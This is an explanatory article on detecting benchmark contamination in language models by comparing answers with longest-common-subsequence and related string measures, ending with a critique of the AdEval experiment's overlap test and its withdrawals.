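# Comparing a model's answers before and after contamination: longest-common-subsequence tests for benchmark memorisation

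## Benchmark contamination and why answers are compared

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, exact or reworded. A model trained on this data can score well on the benchmark without getting any better at the kind of work it tests. One way to look for this is to give the same questions to two versions of a model, a clean one that never trained on the benchmark and a contaminated one that did. The tester then measures how much closer the contaminated model's wording is to the benchmark's. One such measure is the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of characters or words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

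### Benchmarks and how their items leak

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. It has a fixed set of items, each a question or a task, and a rule for scoring the responses. For most items, the benchmark also supplies the text of a reference answer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas such as law and medicine. Each reference answer in MMLU is one letter. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, supplies a full worked solution for each problem. Comparing the wording of answers makes sense only for benchmarks like MATH, because a single letter has no wording to compare.

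A benchmark score is meaningful only if the model has not seen the test items before. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises the traditional method as dividing the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders use the training set however they like, and ranking the models on the test set. With language models, nobody separates the training and test data by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, as do many benchmarks. Jurafsky and Martin point out that MMLU is online, so a model may well have trained on some of its questions.

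A model can train on benchmark items without training on the benchmark's own page. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bugs in public Python projects, and many developers train their models on the code of such projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes automated prompting of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 rounds per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement.

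Contamination can also occur during fine-tuning, when a developer continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Benchmark items can get into that dataset by accident or on purpose. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, list exposure after release, through interactions with users, as another source.

Leaked items need not be exact copies. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) separates exact contamination, where the item appears word for word, from "syntactic" contamination, where it appears as a paraphrase or with extra text in front. Some researchers count translations too. A developer who cleans the training data by searching for exact strings will miss the reworded copies.

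### Why a score can rise without capability

Capability here means being able to solve new problems of the kind the benchmark samples. Memorisation means reproducing text, exactly or almost exactly, because it was in the training data. Either can produce a correct answer, and both kinds of correct answer count equally towards the score.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a contaminated model's score comes from memorisation. They pretrained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training text. Scores rose with the number of copies. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change lowered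 scores to the near-zero level of the uncontaminated models, which were too small to do much competition mathematics, so essentially all of the gain had come from memorisation.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses a different design, which rules out capability as an explanation for higher accuracy. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks has four possible values to fill in, and the correct one is set by a private list, so a solver cannot work it out from the task. Singh trained pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a model) and gave each adapter in a pair the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task had one adapter trained on its answer and one that was not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

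Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed Singh's gain, which averaged 6.3 points with or without it, whereas rewording had eliminated the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' models. This is probably because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a long solution that followed a particular question text, while Singh's only had to link a label to a value, and the paraphrase kept that link. So contamination can raise a score through memorised text, which comparing wordings might detect, or through a simple association, which it probably won't.

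### How a model writes an answer

Whether contamination changes a language model's wording depends on how the model produces text. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each choice becomes part of the context for the next.

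The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. It involves no chance: the same model with the same prompt gives the same answer each time. The alternative is to sample, that is, to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature sets how much randomness the sampling adds. If u(i) is the model's score for token i and τ is the temperature, then

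probability of token i = exp(u(i)/τ) / (sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j).

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect of temperature with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. At a temperature of 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, with "all" at 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why researchers often write "temperature 0" when they mean greedy decoding.

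Greedy decoding is useful for comparing two versions of a model because any difference between their answers to identical prompts comes from the weights. With sampling, the same model can word its answer differently on two tries, and this variation is mixed with the effects of training.

At each position in a training text, training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning a model on a question and its reference answer therefore makes each token of that answer more likely, given the tokens before it.

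Fine-tuning can make the reference answer's tokens more likely without changing the output. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had 0.33. Suppose the reference answer has "the". If fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 0.41 and 0.38, greedy decoding still picks "all", and the text shows no trace of the training. If it moves them to 0.38 and 0.40, greedy decoding picks "the", and everything after that point may change as well, because each token depends on the ones before it. A contaminated model reproduces the reference answer when the reference's token is the most likely one at every step. When that happens at only some of the steps, the answer matches the reference in some stretches and differs in between.

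### Where to look for contamination

A tester can look for contamination in the training data, the model's probabilities or the text it generates, depending mostly on which of these the tester can access.

A tester who has the training data can search it for the benchmark's items. Developers usually do this by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-2's developers looked for shared runs of 8 words and found an average overlap of 3.2% between common test sets and the training text. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used strings of 50 characters. Such matches are the most direct evidence of contamination, but outsiders can rarely look for them. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination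 Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed the training data. The same month, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that developers reported on overlap with test sets for only 9 of 30 models.

The next best evidence is the probability the model gives a text, which should be higher if the model trained on it. This difference can appear even when the generated wording stays the same, as in the example of "all" and "the". The tester needs the probability of each token, which Ravaut and colleagues call gray-box access (white-box access, to the weights themselves, also provides it). However, plain, predictable text gets a high probability whether or not the model trained on it, and when Fu and colleagues tried several such methods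 on actual pretraining data, the results could be close to random guessing. The probabilities are also hard to get. According to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), the interfaces through which companies sell access to frontier models expose little or no probability information.

Some contamination tests need only the model's generated text, which anyone who can use the model can read. Ravaut and colleagues call this black-box access. Some of these tests give the model the first part of a benchmark item and check whether it continues the item word for word. Others hide a name or a date and ask the model to fill it in. Comparing a model's answers with the reference answers, or with the answers of a clean version of the model, also requires only black-box access.

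Comparing answers requires little access to the model, but it relies on the strong assumption that contamination will show in the wording, which it often doesn't. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which verbatim recall required repeated exposure to an item and was more likely with larger models and longer prompts. A before-and-after comparison is also less of a black-box method than it looks. Scoring the answers requires only text, but someone must have both versions of the model, which in experiments usually means being able to fine-tune it.

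### The idea in one example

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Why does bread dough rise?" The texts below are invented.

| Text | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Reference answer | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. |
| Clean model's answer | Dough rises because yeast ferments it. The gas this makes gets caught in the stretchy dough and puffs it up. |
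| Contaminated model's answer | Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gets trapped in the gluten as bubbles. |

The wording of the two answers hints at contamination, but their accuracy doesn't, because both are correct. The clean model phrases the answer its own way and shares only scattered words with the reference. The contaminated model matches the reference for twelve words and then differs slightly.

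The clean model's answer shows how close the model comes to the reference without having seen it. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a short factual question has few natural answers and most of them will mention yeast and carbon dioxide. A shift towards the reference after contamination is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model memorised any single item, since fine-tuning on any collection of crisp textbook answers might change the wording in the same way.

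This comparison can test either a model or a benchmark. When testers don't know whether a later version of a model trained on the benchmark, a marked shift towards the reference answers is evidence that it did. To test the benchmark, they contaminate a model on purpose and check whether its answers change. If the answers change little, that is evidence that the benchmark resists contamination. Yang (2025), in *AdEval*, used LCS in this second way to argue that questions newly generated from an old benchmark resist contamination.

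## How the longest-common-subsequence score is computed

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is what remains after deleting as few symbols as possible from each to make them identical. For "bread" and "beard" it is "bead", which you get by removing the "r" from either word. The symbols here are letters, but they can also be words or tokens. Two texts can have several longest common subsequences, but this doesn't affect the score because only their length counts.

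### The recurrence and its cost

The standard method for finding the LCS, dynamic programming, solves the problem for short beginnings of the two texts and builds up from there. Listing every subsequence of one text and checking whether it also occurs in the other becomes impractical as texts get longer, because there are 2^n ways to choose which symbols of an n-symbol text to keep. For a sentence of 33 letters, that is more than 8 billion.

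Write L(i, j) for the length of the LCS of the first i symbols of one text and the first j symbols of the other. If i or j is 0, then L(i, j) = 0, because an empty text shares nothing with any other. Otherwise:

- If symbol i of the first text is the same as symbol j of the second, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If the two symbols differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

When two texts end in the same symbol, matching those final symbols never shortens the common subsequence, so the maximum length is 1 plus the maximum length for the texts without them. When the final symbols differ, they can't match each other, so at least one goes unused. The maximum length is then the larger of the two values found by dropping the final symbol from one text or the other.

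Here is the full table for "bread" (down the side) and "beard" (along the top):

|  | (empty) | b | e | a | r | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In row "e", column "e", the letters match, so the cell takes the number diagonally up and to the left (1) and adds 1. In row "a", column "r", the letters differ, so the cell takes the larger of the number above (2) and the number to the left (3). The bottom right cell holds the answer, 4. Walking back from that cell towards the top left and noting the letter at each diagonal step gives the letters in reverse order, d, a, e, b.

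Computing time grows with the product of the two answers' lengths. Two answers of 2,000 characters each require a table of 4 million cells, which a compiled program fills in well under a second. The program only has to keep two rows in memory if it is computing the length of the longest common subsequence and not the subsequence itself. Comparing the same answers by words instead of characters takes far fewer steps.

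Quadratic growth matters for very long texts, and theorists used to have a strong reason to think it unavoidable. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states the standard result that no algorithm can compute edit distance, a close relative of the LCS, in substantially less than quadratic time unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH was a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take on certain logic problems, and Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams showed in 2015 that it implied a similar limit for the LCS. OpenAI refuted SETH in October 2026. The refutation removes that reason for thinking quadratic time unavoidable, but it doesn't provide a faster algorithm, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences researchers drew from SETH may still be true. None of this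 affects benchmark answers, which are short enough for the simple table.

### From a length to a score

An LCS of 30 words is a lot for two 35-word answers and very little for two 500-word essays, so the length needs a divisor. LCS similarity divides by the length of the longer text:

LCS similarity = L / max(m, n),

where L is the length of the LCS, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The result runs from 0, for texts with no symbol in common, to 1, for identical texts. Yang uses this formula in AdEval.

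Suppose the reference answer to an arithmetic question is "add the two numbers then divide by three". Before contamination the model answers "first divide the total by three", and afterwards it answers "add the two numbers and then divide by three". The clean answer shares at most three words in order with the reference, for example "divide by three". The score divides this count by the length of the longer text, here the eight-word reference, which gives 3/8. The contaminated answer contains all eight words of the reference in order but is nine words long, so it scores 8/9.

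ROUGE-L, which comes from research on machine-written summaries, uses the same L to compute precision, the share of the output that the LCS covers, and recall, the share of the reference that it covers. Their harmonic mean, F1, is the usual way to combine them and simplifies to 2L / (m + n).

| Answer | LCS (words) | LCS similarity | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
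| Clean | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/6 = 0.500 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.429 |
| Contaminated | 8 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 8/8 = 1.000 | 0.941 |

F1 equals L divided by the average of the two lengths, so it is never lower than LCS similarity, and the two are equal only when the texts are equally long or share nothing. Some versions of ROUGE-L also weight recall more heavily than precision. A ROUGE-L of 0.6 in one paper and an LCS similarity of 0.6 in another therefore don't necessarily mean the same amount of overlap, even if both count words.

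### Other ways to compare two texts

Several other string measures turn up in contamination research, and they can disagree sharply about the same pair of texts.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that both texts contain. It is computed with a similar table, except that a mismatch resets the cell to 0 instead of carrying the best result forward.

Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In its table, a match copies the diagonal cell, and a mismatch takes the smallest of the three neighbouring cells and adds 1. Without substitutions, the distance would be m + n − 2L, so the LCS and edit distance carry nearly the same information. A low distance means high similarity, and testers usually divide it by a length to compare texts of different lengths.

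N-gram overlap counts the n-grams that the two texts share, wherever they appear. BLEU, which originated in machine translation, applies this to runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length, it computes the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. In its basic form, BLEU is zero if any of the four shares is zero. The clean answer above shares no run of three words with the reference, so it scores 0.

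To see how the measures differ, take the same reference, "add the two numbers then divide by three", and change it in three ways:

| Change | Output | LCS similarity | Longest unbroken run | Edit distance | Reference word pairs found | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted word | add the two numbers and then divide by three | 0.889 | 4 words | 1 | 6 of 7 | 0.60 |
| Moved clause | divide by three then add the two numbers | 0.500 | 4 words | 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.52 |
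| Synonym | add the two figures then divide by three | 0.875 | 4 words | 1 | 5 of 7 | 0.50 |

An inserted word or a synonym barely changes LCS similarity or edit distance. It lowers BLEU much more, because it breaks every longer run of words that includes it. Inserting "and" leaves only two of the output's six four-word runs intact. The longest unbroken run falls from eight words to four in all three cases, so its length doesn't distinguish them.

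Moving the clause has the opposite effect. An LCS must keep words in the same order as both texts, so it can include "add the two numbers" or "divide by three" but not both, and the score drops to a half. The edit distance is 8, the same as for two eight-word texts with no words in common. The n-gram measures lose only the word sequences that span the boundary between the two clauses.

None of these measures takes meaning into account. BLEU scores the moved clause slightly higher than the synonym, even though the synonym leaves the instruction unchanged and the moved clause describes a different calculation. This is less of a problem for detecting copied text than for grading, because the tester only needs to know whether the wording came from the reference. A tester who expects near-copies with small edits has good reason to prefer the LCS or edit distance, but n-grams are better for detecting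 whole sentences reproduced in a new order.

The main weakness of the LCS as evidence of copying is that it does not penalise gaps, so eight matching words in a row count as much as eight scattered over a page. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024), a study of the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, illustrates this by comparing "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" with a text that contains "a crown on a dog". In characters, the two share the subsequence "crown o a dog", which takes its "c" from "quick", "rown" from "brown", the next "o" from "fox" and "a" from "lazy". Ignoring spaces, this matches ten of the twelve letters in the shorter phrase, but it is not evidence of copying. The longest unbroken run of shared letters is only "rown" (the paper gives "own"). For this reason, Freeman and colleagues added the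 longest common substring to their measures and made it their main one.

### Characters, words and tokens

The fox example depends on counting characters, because the two phrases share only one word, "dog". In the arithmetic example, the reference has 33 characters without spaces, the clean answer has 26, and their LCS has 16. Counting characters instead of words raises the clean answer's score from 0.375 to 16/33, or 0.485, and the contaminated answer's from 0.889 to 33/36, or 0.917. The clean answer gains more because some letters match by accident. Besides "divide by three", its LCS includes the "rst" of "first", which also appears in order in the reference's "numbers then". The gap between the two answers, which is what a tester hopes to detect, therefore narrows from 0.51 to 0.43.

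Character-level scores handle small variations in form better. A word-level score finds no match between "divide" and "divides", whereas a character-level score matches six of the seven letters in "divides". Characters are also the natural unit for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A word-level score for Chinese needs a program to split the text into words, and two programs may split it differently.

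When answers are compared token by token, the same two answers can score differently depending on the tokenizer, because different models split text in different ways. Freeman and colleagues computed BLEU on words instead of tokens to avoid this when comparing models from several companies.

Cleaning the texts before scoring also affects the score. Yang removes spaces and punctuation, which is sensible if the aim is to ignore layout. Otherwise, a model that puts its answer in a bulleted list would lose points for the list markers, and two answers with many spaces would gain points for the spaces. But removing punctuation also turns "3.5" into "35" and "−3" into "3" if the program treats the decimal point and the minus sign as punctuation. In mathematics or code, this can make a wrong answer look identical to a right one. Most programs also treat "Add" and "add" as different words, so evaluators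 have to decide whether to ignore capitalisation.

No single setting is correct, but the tester has to use the same one for the clean and contaminated models and report it. A threshold chosen for word-level scores doesn't apply to character-level scores.

### How unequal lengths cap the score

The LCS can't be longer than the shorter text. Dividing by the longer text therefore puts a ceiling on the score:

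LCS similarity ≤ min(m, n) / max(m, n).

If the reference answer has 50 characters and the model writes 200, the score can't exceed 50/200 = 0.25, even if the model recites the whole reference word for word and then adds 150 characters of explanation. A tester who looked only at the score would see less overlap in this fully recited answer than in the clean arithmetic answer above.

Other divisors score this case differently. ROUGE-L F1 gives the complete recitation 0.40, since 50 is two fifths of the average length of 125. Recall, which divides by the length of the reference alone, gives it 1.00. But recall can also give a high score to unrelated text, because a long enough text contains almost any short text as a scattered subsequence. With 26 equally likely letters, it takes 26 letters on average to find the next one needed. About 1,300 random letters will therefore typically contain a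 given 50-letter reference in full, and recall would score them at or near 1. Dividing by the longer text would score them at most 50/1,300, which is under 0.04.

Neither choice works well when the lengths differ greatly. The simplest remedy is to report precision and recall separately, with the lengths. High recall, low precision and a long unbroken run would suggest that a longer answer contains a copy of the reference.

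The cap is a particular problem in a before-and-after comparison because fine-tuning on short reference answers can make a model's answers shorter. If an answer shrinks from 200 characters to 60, the cap against a 50-character reference rises from 0.25 to 0.83. Some of the increase in the average score may then come from length alone.

### How much unrelated texts overlap

A score of 0 is the wrong baseline for "no copying", as the fox and crown example shows. Mathematicians have studied the baseline for random strings since 1975, when Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff considered two strings of n symbols, where each symbol is drawn independently from an alphabet of k equally likely symbols. As n grows, the expected LCS length divided by n approaches the Chvátal–Sankoff constant, which depends only on k. Because the two strings are equally long, this constant is also the LCS similarity expected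 by chance.

Nobody knows the exact constants for alphabets of two or more symbols, but there are proven bounds. Heineman, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences*, computed these lower bounds:

| Alphabet size | The constant is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 0.614 |
| 6 | 0.499 |
| 8 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.394 |

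In simulations, two long, independent random strings of zeros and ones have an average LCS similarity of about 0.812. The proven upper bound on this average is 0.826.

The constant falls slowly as the alphabet size k grows. Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek proved in *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets* that the constant multiplied by √k approaches 2. For very large alphabets the chance level is therefore close to 2/√k, so making the alphabet four times as large only halves it. This approximation is much too high for small alphabets (for k = 4 it would give 1).

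For 26 equally likely letters, an equation in *Optimal alignments of longest common subsequences and their path properties* (2014) gives an upper bound of about 0.40. From simulations, Ning and Choi (2013), in *Systematic assessment of the expected length, variance and distribution*, suggest the approximation 2/(√k + 1) for k letters, which gives 0.33 for 26. The approximation slightly exceeds the proven upper bound for k = 2, so it can't be exact, but it is close enough for a rough estimate.

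Some letters are more common than others in real text, which raises the chance level because common letters often match each other. Ning and Choi cite a conjecture for estimating this effect. It uses an effective alphabet size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared symbol frequencies, rounded down. The constant for an alphabet of that many equally likely symbols should be an upper limit for the real alphabet's constant. For English letters the effective size is about 15, and Ning and Choi's approximation then gives a constant of about 0.41.

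Written Chinese uses several thousand characters. If 3,000 of them were equally likely, the chance level would be below 0.04. But a few characters are extremely common (的 alone makes up around 4% of running text), so the effective size is probably a few hundred and the chance level nearer 0.1. Similarly, English has tens of thousands of words, but "the", "of", "and" and a few others are so frequent that the effective size is only about 100, which gives a chance level just under 0.2.

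These are estimates for symbols drawn independently, and I would expect—no real text is like that.

Two English answers share spelling patterns and stock phrases, and two answers to the same question also share its vocabulary, so the true baseline is probably higher. The constants describe very long strings, and short ones overlap less on average but vary more. For strings of length 10 made from two symbols, Ning and Choi's exact calculations give an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, while the constant is roughly 0.81.

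A tester can measure the chance baseline directly by scoring each answer against the reference for a different question. Without that baseline, a character-level similarity of 0.45 between two English texts is little evidence of memorisation, whereas a word-level similarity of 0.45 would be well above chance.

Freeman and colleagues' results show how large the baseline can be. They prompted GPT-4 to recite New York Times articles, including 99 that the newspaper had listed in its lawsuit as memorised and 90 published after the model's training had ended. With their simplest prompt, the average LCS was 1,729 characters for the lawsuit articles and 1,286 characters, or 74% as long, for the later articles, which GPT-4 could not have memorised. For the longest unbroken run, the averages were 65 and 29 characters, a ratio of only 45%.

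The comparison is flawed because the LCS figures are raw lengths, which can be higher just because the articles are longer, and because the averages leave out the 53% of lawsuit articles for which GPT-4 refused or a filter blocked the output. Those may well include the articles it had memorised best. Still, the difference between the two measures is consistent with the theory. In random text, the LCS grows in proportion to the length, while the longest unbroken run grows only with the logarithm of the length, so chance contributes far less to a long run than to a long subsequence.

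## The AdEval experiment and what its two scores compare

AdEval is a method for replacing the questions in an old benchmark with new ones on the same subject. To test whether the new questions resist contamination, Yang fine-tuned a model on a set of old questions and measured LCS similarity on both sets. The score rose by 24.6 percentage points on the old questions and by 0.02 points on the new ones. This result is hard to trust because Yang has withdrawn the paper twice, the second time with a comment about data falsification, and because the description of the test doesn't match the scores.

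### How AdEval writes questions

In AdEval, a language model first lists an old question's "knowledge points" (the general concepts it tests) and states its main idea. The model then searches online and writes a paragraph explaining each knowledge point. From that paragraph it writes a new multiple-choice question, or a set of six, one for each level of Bloom's taxonomy (a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating). A further step rewrites questions to make them harder. Yang instructs the model to change the old question's focus and format and to make the new one at least as difficult.

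One of Yang's examples starts from a school science question about a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact, where the right answer is that its days get shorter. AdEval's version introduces symbols for the planet's angular momentum and day length before and after the impact, and asks which pair of inequalities is correct. A model that has memorised the original answer can't repeat it word for word, but it can still use it to rule out the two options in which the day gets longer.

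Yang compares AdEval with two other ways of generating questions, Auto-Dataset and LatestEval. Their versions of the planet question are much closer to the original than AdEval's, and in both the right answer is still that the day gets shorter.

### The withdrawals

Yang posted the paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in January 2025 and withdrew it in February. A new version went up on 3 March, and Yang withdrew it on 7 March. The archive's entry for the second withdrawal includes a comment that there are "serious academic problems in this paper, such as data falsification and plagiarism". Yang probably wrote the comment, because whoever withdraws a paper enters the reason in the comments field, according to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*.

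The current version dates from 12 August 2025. Anyone can download it, and the same comment still appears beside it. According to another help page, *To replace an article*, authors should use the comments field to explain why they are posting a new version. The comment may therefore be a warning about the August text, or it may just be left over from March. The falsified data aren't identified and could be from the overlap test or from another experiment, so all of AdEval's figures are doubtful, and no statistical analysis of them can resolve that doubt.

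### The overlap test

Yang ran the overlap test on one model, Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, which has about 7 billion weights. An appendix refers to Qwen2-7B-Chat instead, which would be a later generation.

The old questions came from BELLE, a Chinese project that released training and test data for chat models. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation set of 2,210 instructions in 12 categories, including 190 open questions, 189 closed questions and 200 mathematics problems. ChatGPT wrote the answers and human annotators corrected them. The project also has a training set of 2 million instructions. Yang doesn't report which part of BELLE the test used, how many items it included or how long the answers were.

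Yang contaminated the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, was 8 here. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and training went through the data twice.

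Both versions of the model then answered the questions at temperature 0. Yang removed spaces and punctuation from the texts and computed LCS similarity in characters, with these results:

| Questions | Clean model | Contaminated model | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original BELLE questions | 17.57% | 42.17% | +24.60 |
| AdEval's questions | 18.63% | 18.65% | +0.02 |

An average of about 42% could arise in very different ways. The contaminated model might have recited 30% of the reference answers perfectly while its other answers stayed at the clean average. Or every answer might have moved 24.6 points closer to its reference without any being a copy. The first pattern would be strong evidence of memorised items, while the second could come from a general change in style. Yang reports only the averages, so readers can't tell these patterns apart.

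The same appendix includes training curves for Qwen2-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, in which the loss approaches 0 after 35 steps. A loss near 0 means that the model gives almost all the probability to the correct next token. If the Qwen curve is from the BELLE run, an overlap of 42% is surprisingly low, because greedy decoding should then reproduce most of the reference answers almost exactly. The curve may instead be from fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to learn one letter per question.

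### Which texts the scores compare

Yang says the test compares the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. That would be before-after overlap, the similarity between the clean and contaminated models' answers to the same question. This produces one number per set of questions, but the table has a separate number for each model.

The clean model's 17.57% can't be the overlap between answers before and after contamination, because there are no post-contamination answers to compare with at that point. It also can't come from comparing two runs of the clean model, since greedy decoding would give the same answer twice and a score of 100%.

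The table makes much more sense if the scores measure overlap with the benchmark's reference answers, since that gives one number for the clean model and one for the contaminated model. The clean score is also plausible, because the chance level for unrelated Chinese texts is probably somewhere near 10%, and two answers to the same question should overlap more than that.

An earlier version of the paper is no clearer. Its conclusion covers results on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions), and its reference list has no entry for BELLE, so Yang probably added the overlap test later. Most likely, the scores are overlaps with the reference and the description is wrong, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

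### Why the difference matters

Memorisation raises the overlap between a model's answer and the reference, but lowers the overlap between its answers before and after contamination. In the earlier arithmetic example, the clean answer was "first divide the total by three" and the contaminated answer was "add the two numbers and then divide by three". Contamination raised the overlap with the reference from 0.375 to 0.889. The two answers share only three words in order, and the longer one has nine words, so the before-after overlap is 3/9 = 0.333. A tester who expected memorisation to produce a high before-after overlap would wrongly conclude that the model had not memorised the answer.

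| Texts compared | What a high value can mean | What a low value can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean answer and reference | The question has few natural wordings, or the "clean" model had already seen it | The model words the answer in its own way |
| Contaminated answer and reference | The model copied the reference, or would have written something similar anyway | The model didn't copy, or it added a lot of text around the copy |
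| Clean answer and contaminated answer | Fine-tuning hardly changed the answer | Fine-tuning changed the answer, either towards the reference or in some other direction |

The link between the measures is easiest to see with the edit distance that allows only insertions and deletions, m + n − 2L. Changing one text into another by way of a third never takes fewer edits than changing it directly. So fine-tuning can't bring an answer closer to the reference by more than the distance between the clean and contaminated answers. In the arithmetic example, the clean answer is 8 edits from the reference and the contaminated answer is 1 edit from it. That gain of 7 is less than the 9 edits between the two answers.

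A big move towards the reference therefore requires a big change in the answer. If all the BELLE texts had the same length, a rise from 17.57% to 42.17% would imply an average before-after overlap of at most 75.4%. But an answer can change completely without getting closer to the reference, for example because the model has switched to a terser style.

The two readings of the 18.65% score on AdEval's questions lead to opposite conclusions. If it is the contaminated model's overlap with the new reference answers, the model is no closer to them than it was before. If it were the overlap between the model's answers before and after contamination, fine-tuning on the old questions would have rewritten nearly all of the model's answers to the new ones, which would be a strange result to call resistance to contamination.

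Publishing both the before-after overlap and the overlap with the reference would remove the ambiguity. If the before-after overlap was low, a rise in overlap with the reference would show that the answers had moved towards the benchmark's wording. If overlap with the reference stayed flat, fine-tuning would have changed the answers in some other way.

### Whether the new questions resist contamination

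Training on the old questions didn't raise the score on the new ones, so Yang concludes that AdEval's questions resist contamination. But assuming the scores are genuine and measure overlap with the reference, the score on the new questions would probably stay flat even if contamination affected the answers.

The contaminated model learned the wording of BELLE's reference answers, but AdEval's questions have different reference answers. If the model answers a new question by repeating the memorised answer to the old one, its overlap score against the new reference answer could stay the same or even fall. To detect this repetition, Yang would also have had to compare the answers to the new questions with the old reference answers.

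It is also unclear what the new reference answers are. BELLE's came from ChatGPT, with corrections by annotators. The prompts Yang published for writing AdEval's questions all specify multiple-choice questions, whose answers are letters from A to D. If the test used those letters as references, the similarity for a correct answer would depend mostly on how much else the model wrote. A five-character reply that included the right letter would score 20%, before or after contamination. If the test used longer reference answers, Yang doesn't explain where they came from.

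Shorter answers could account for part of the rise on the old questions, because of the length cap. In an invented example with a 100-character reference, a clean answer of 400 characters with an LCS of 70 scores 17.5%. If fine-tuning cuts the answer to 120 characters and the LCS to 50, the score rises to 41.7%, even though the answer now contains less of the reference. These scores are very close to the ones for BELLE.

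The flat score on AdEval's questions is weak evidence against this explanation. A general habit of writing shorter answers should have changed that score too, but the new references may have a different length or format. Held-out BELLE items, with references from the same source, would be a better control.

Yang gives no confidence intervals for the overlap scores, but this matters little for the old questions. Even with only 100 items and a standard deviation of 30 points in the change per item, the standard error of the average change would be 3 points, far less than the observed change of 24.6 points.

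The change on the new questions is oddly small. Fine-tuning usually moves individual scores up and down even if it doesn't help, because one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. If there were 100 items and the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 1 point, and an average change as small as 0.02 points would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Such a small change would be unremarkable if there were thousands of items, or if fine-tuning had left most of the answers exactly as they were. The overlap between the answers to AdEval's questions before and after fine-tuning would show whether most were unchanged, because an unchanged answer scores 100%.

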